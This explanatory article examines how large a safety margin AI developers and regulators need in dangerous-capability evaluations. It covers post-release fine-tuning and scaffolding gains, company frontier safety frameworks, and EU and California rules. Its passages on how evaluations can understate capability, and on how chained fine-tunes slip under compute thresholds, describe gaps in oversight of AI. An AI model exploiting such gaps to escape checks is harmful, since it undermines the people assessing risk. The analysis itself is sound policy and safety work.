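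A hosted model's exposure ends when the developer withdraws it. If the developer retests regularly and acts on the results, the margin only has to cover the time until the next test plus the time needed to respond. Public weights have no end date, so the five years in the table are an arbitrary choice. The period could instead end when better unrestricted models make the old one irrelevant, but nobody knows that date at release. A stolen model moves from the first or second row to the third, so a developer that relies on a short period is also relying on its security to prevent theft.

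The formula assumes smooth growth, which is doubtful over short periods. DeepSeek-R1 came out about a month after DeepSeek-V3 and scored twice as high on the AIME mathematics competition. Even with assumed growth of tenfold a year, the formula would have allowed for only a 1.2-fold gain in that month. For a hosted model that is retested often, the allowance for error therefore probably matters more than the growth rate.

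### From compute to a test score

Developers measure danger by how often a model completes a dangerous task. To convert a safety margin from compute into a score, they need a curve that relates compute to the completion rate.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds half the time. In the earlier invented example about persistence, each tenfold increase in compute added 1 to the log-odds of success. The next table shows the highest score that leaves enough room for later improvement on that curve and on one twice as steep.

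| Margin | Highest acceptable score, original curve | Highest acceptable score, steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 13% |
| 100 | 12% | 2% |
| 243 | 8% | 0.8% |

The same margin of 100 could mean stopping at 12% or at 2%. Nobody has fitted a reliable curve of this kind for most dangerous tasks, and for tasks that require tools, even unlimited compute might not substitute for the enhancement. Low limits are also hard to check, because testers would need about 165 attempts without a single success to be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 1.8% of the time.

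Z.ai's fine-tuning of GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 gives some idea of how quickly a margin can disappear. It raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%, which is equivalent to using 20 times the compute on the original curve, or 4.5 times on the steeper one. On the original curve, two months of work would have used up more than the two-year margin, which is ninefold at a rate of threefold a year.

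Setting the margin in odds and skipping the conversion may be more practical. In the earlier examples of developers improving the same base model, later work multiplied the odds of success by between 1 and about 6. If a 50% success rate is dangerous, allowing for a sixfold increase in the odds would mean acting at 14%. Those examples are a selective sample, and few of the benchmarks measured dangerous skills, but this method at least uses the quantity that testers observe.

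### Acting below the danger level

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available, treat the result as a lower bound, and apply protective measures such as restricted deployment at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. Developers could set that lower level by reducing the success rate that counts as passing a task, or the number of tasks a model has to pass.

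Their example was Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks. If real danger begins at a 50% success rate, a 10% pass mark gives a compute margin of about a factor of 160 on the original curve above and about 13 on the steeper one.

The same policy set an explicit safety margin of a factor of 6 in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. Anthropic was to test again after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of enhancements. This margin is large enough if enhancements multiply effective compute by three each year. A model just short of both limits would then have gained a factor of 4 from training and 1.3 from enhancements, or 5.3 in all. If enhancements multiplied it by ten each year, the total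 would be 7.1, which exceeds the margin, and the model could pass the danger level before its next test.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, which would have brought the total to 6.9 even at threefold a year, but it also dropped the fixed margin. Teams would instead match the effort expected of potential attackers and informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect the results. According to the change log in its current policy, Anthropic had found that specific methods could become outdated and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise margin. The three-month interval had also pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones.

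The company had not fully kept to the old rules either. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that some tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. One round of tests also finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing techniques seem more serious than the delay, because tests without them may understate what the model can already do, in which case some or all of the margin is gone on the day of the test.

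### What the companies do now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, reasoning that a pause by one careful developer could let less careful ones set the pace.

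The version in force since July 2026 has no numerical margin. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering every model it offers to the public, with a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable one. Because the reports cover old models for as long as they stay on sale, they can take later enhancements into account. But they rest on an overall argument about risk, so outsiders can't easily check how much later improvement Anthropic has allowed for. If the argument depends heavily on marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

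OpenAI states the lower-bound principle most strongly. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in use, because scaffolds and other methods keep improving, and commits the company to reassess its tests as they do. The framework does not quantify this uncertainty. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit European and Californian law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

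Google DeepMind relies on early-warning tests. It applies safety and security measures before a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels", the points at which the company expects severe risk without further safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. Acting early leaves some room for later gains, but the company again decides how much. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability.

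Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the most detailed testing rules of the four. Testers give an agent a scaffold suited to the task and let it use tokens until it stops improving or reaches the limit of its context. They also read its transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix. If Meta might publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, it trains the model in the dangerous domain to estimate an upper bound on its capability.

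Meta's first screen for hacking also has a safety margin. A model goes on to harder tests if it solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category within ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a 13% success rate per attempt is enough to reach that threshold. Until the harder tests are complete, Meta rates such a model as high risk and doesn't deploy it.

Meta prepares its test version with the tools and scaffolds of "the current ecosystem". This narrows the elicitation gap but doesn't allow for methods that appear later. Meta deals with those mainly by issuing a new report, for example when it releases a model with new tools or scaffolding, or when a change in circumstances materially alters its assessment. An outsider's new scaffold could presumably count as such a change, but if the weights were already published, the new report would come too late to affect their release.

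Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria in December 2025. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. They also argue that better scaffolding may require new safeguards even if the model stays the same. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

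Thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17%. A company that adopted the best practice found on every criterion would have scored 39%. Continuous monitoring falls under risk treatment, where the median was 21% and the best practices combined would have scored 54%. Both categories cover much more than later enhancement, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well companies plan for it. They also measure written commitments, which may differ from practice, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies.

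### Why compute thresholds miss cheap enhancements

Laws can't easily depend on safety margins that companies choose for themselves, and several use training compute instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 calculations is at half the threshold. Fine-tuning it with 1% as much compute might produce a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some dangerous task. The model would perform that task like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 calculations, which is 2.5 times the threshold, but its recorded compute would be only 5.05 × 10^24. If the gain came from a prompt or a scaffold, the recorded compute wouldn't change.

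A regulator could lower the threshold to allow for this. A margin of 9 would put it at about 1.1 × 10^24, and a margin of 100 would put it at 10^23. Each reduction would bring in many more models, most of them harmless, and more developers with few resources for compliance.

Compute is useful as a first screen because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, and very few organisations can afford the largest runs. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose extending such rules to enhancements and deployment while keeping oversight of training. They are concerned that a system for finding large training runs would miss cheap enhancements, which far more people can make.

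### The European rules

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them were due to begin in August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain.

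The July 2025 version of the Code's safety chapter covers later improvement more directly than most company policies do. Signatories must match their elicitation to what people intending misuse could realistically achieve, and to the tools and scaffolds expected in use. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also include a safety margin, and in setting it they must consider weak elicitation and capability improvements after the assessment. The Code gives no formula or minimum for the margin, so two companies could comply with very different ones.

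A signatory has to update its report to the AI Office on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. A breakthrough like reasoning training would be a plausible reason for an early update. Open release doesn't remove these duties. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk still have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents.

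It is less clear who is responsible for an improved version. As Tse and colleagues describe the rules, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider once the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's cutoff of one-third of the original training compute makes this rule easier to apply, but it has the same weakness as other compute thresholds. For example, the training that turned the smallest PaLM into Minerva would fall below the cutoff, despite producing large gains in mathematics.

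A chain of modifications is even harder to handle. If three companies in turn each trained the same model further with 20% of its original compute, they would add 60% in total, but none would pass the one-third threshold alone. The original provider could hardly have tested the final model, and the last company might know little about the earlier changes. A threshold based on the modified model's capabilities would handle such cases better, but small developers would then have to test for dangerous capabilities to find out whether the law applied to them.

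California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A promise to leave an "appropriate" margin would be especially hard to enforce. A numerical margin would be easier to enforce, but companies may be less willing to publish one for that reason.

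### Lower thresholds for open weights

The framework by Tse and colleagues comes from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. They argue that the danger threshold should be set at a lower tested capability for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because more people can modify an open-weight model and the developer can't monitor them. They also say developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get from it through fine-tuning.

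The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. An open release reaches all of them at once, and a professional team can share its modified version with ordinary users.

Developers should fully release a model only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and later modified versions. If the risk falls in a middle category, they can give access in stages or to approved users. Models that cross a red line stay unreleased until a new evaluation. Developers should retest the affected parts after a material change in training data, post-training, architecture, tools, agent abilities or the form of release.

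These principles are sensible, but they don't determine how much lower the threshold should be. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment that also considers society's ability to withstand harm, which could let thresholds rise as defences improve. They also recommend lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier. That could be a mistake where post-release gains are large, because a model well below the frontier in June may be much closer to it by August with the same base model.

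### Large margins or close monitoring

The burden of a safety margin is easier to judge when expressed as time. Anthropic's 2024 estimates imply that the best models improve as if training compute grew about 35-fold a year, including threefold growth from enhancements. At that pace, a developer with a margin of 9 begins restricting its models about 7 months earlier than if it waited for them to reach the danger level, and one with a margin of 243 begins about 19 months earlier. If enhancements grew tenfold a year and everything else stayed the same, restrictions would begin about a year early with a margin of 100 and about two and a half years early with a margin of 100,000.

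Open models already trail closed ones in hacking by roughly seven months, so a developer of open models might accept a margin of that length for a severe risk. A margin of two and a half years would rule out nearly every model that anyone still wanted to use, including many that would never have become dangerous. Defenders and researchers would lose access too, and the margin might prevent little harm if other developers published similar models. A very large margin also relies on test scores near zero, where a few lucky successes could block the release of a harmless model.

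Monitoring can replace much of the safety margin for hosted models. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could analyse what customers send and receive and, if they see a dangerous enhancement, limit features or how often customers can use the model. If a developer could reliably notice and stop such an enhancement within a month, it would need a margin of only 1.1 for expected growth of threefold a year, or 1.2 for tenfold. It would still have to allow for sudden jumps, attackers who avoid detection, and theft of the model.

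When a model's weights are public, the developer can only collect indirect evidence. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for misuse of comparable hosted models, examining modified versions on public websites and sharing warnings between organisations. These measures can help defenders respond, but they can't shorten the period of exposure.

A developer can still use monitoring before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues include staged deployment among the methods that need more research, because it lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their plans while they still can. If the developer hosted the model for six months and let customers fine-tune it, the developer could measure how much they improved the model and set the final margin from that result. Customers would have to be free to try ambitious modifications, and the test would still miss methods invented later.
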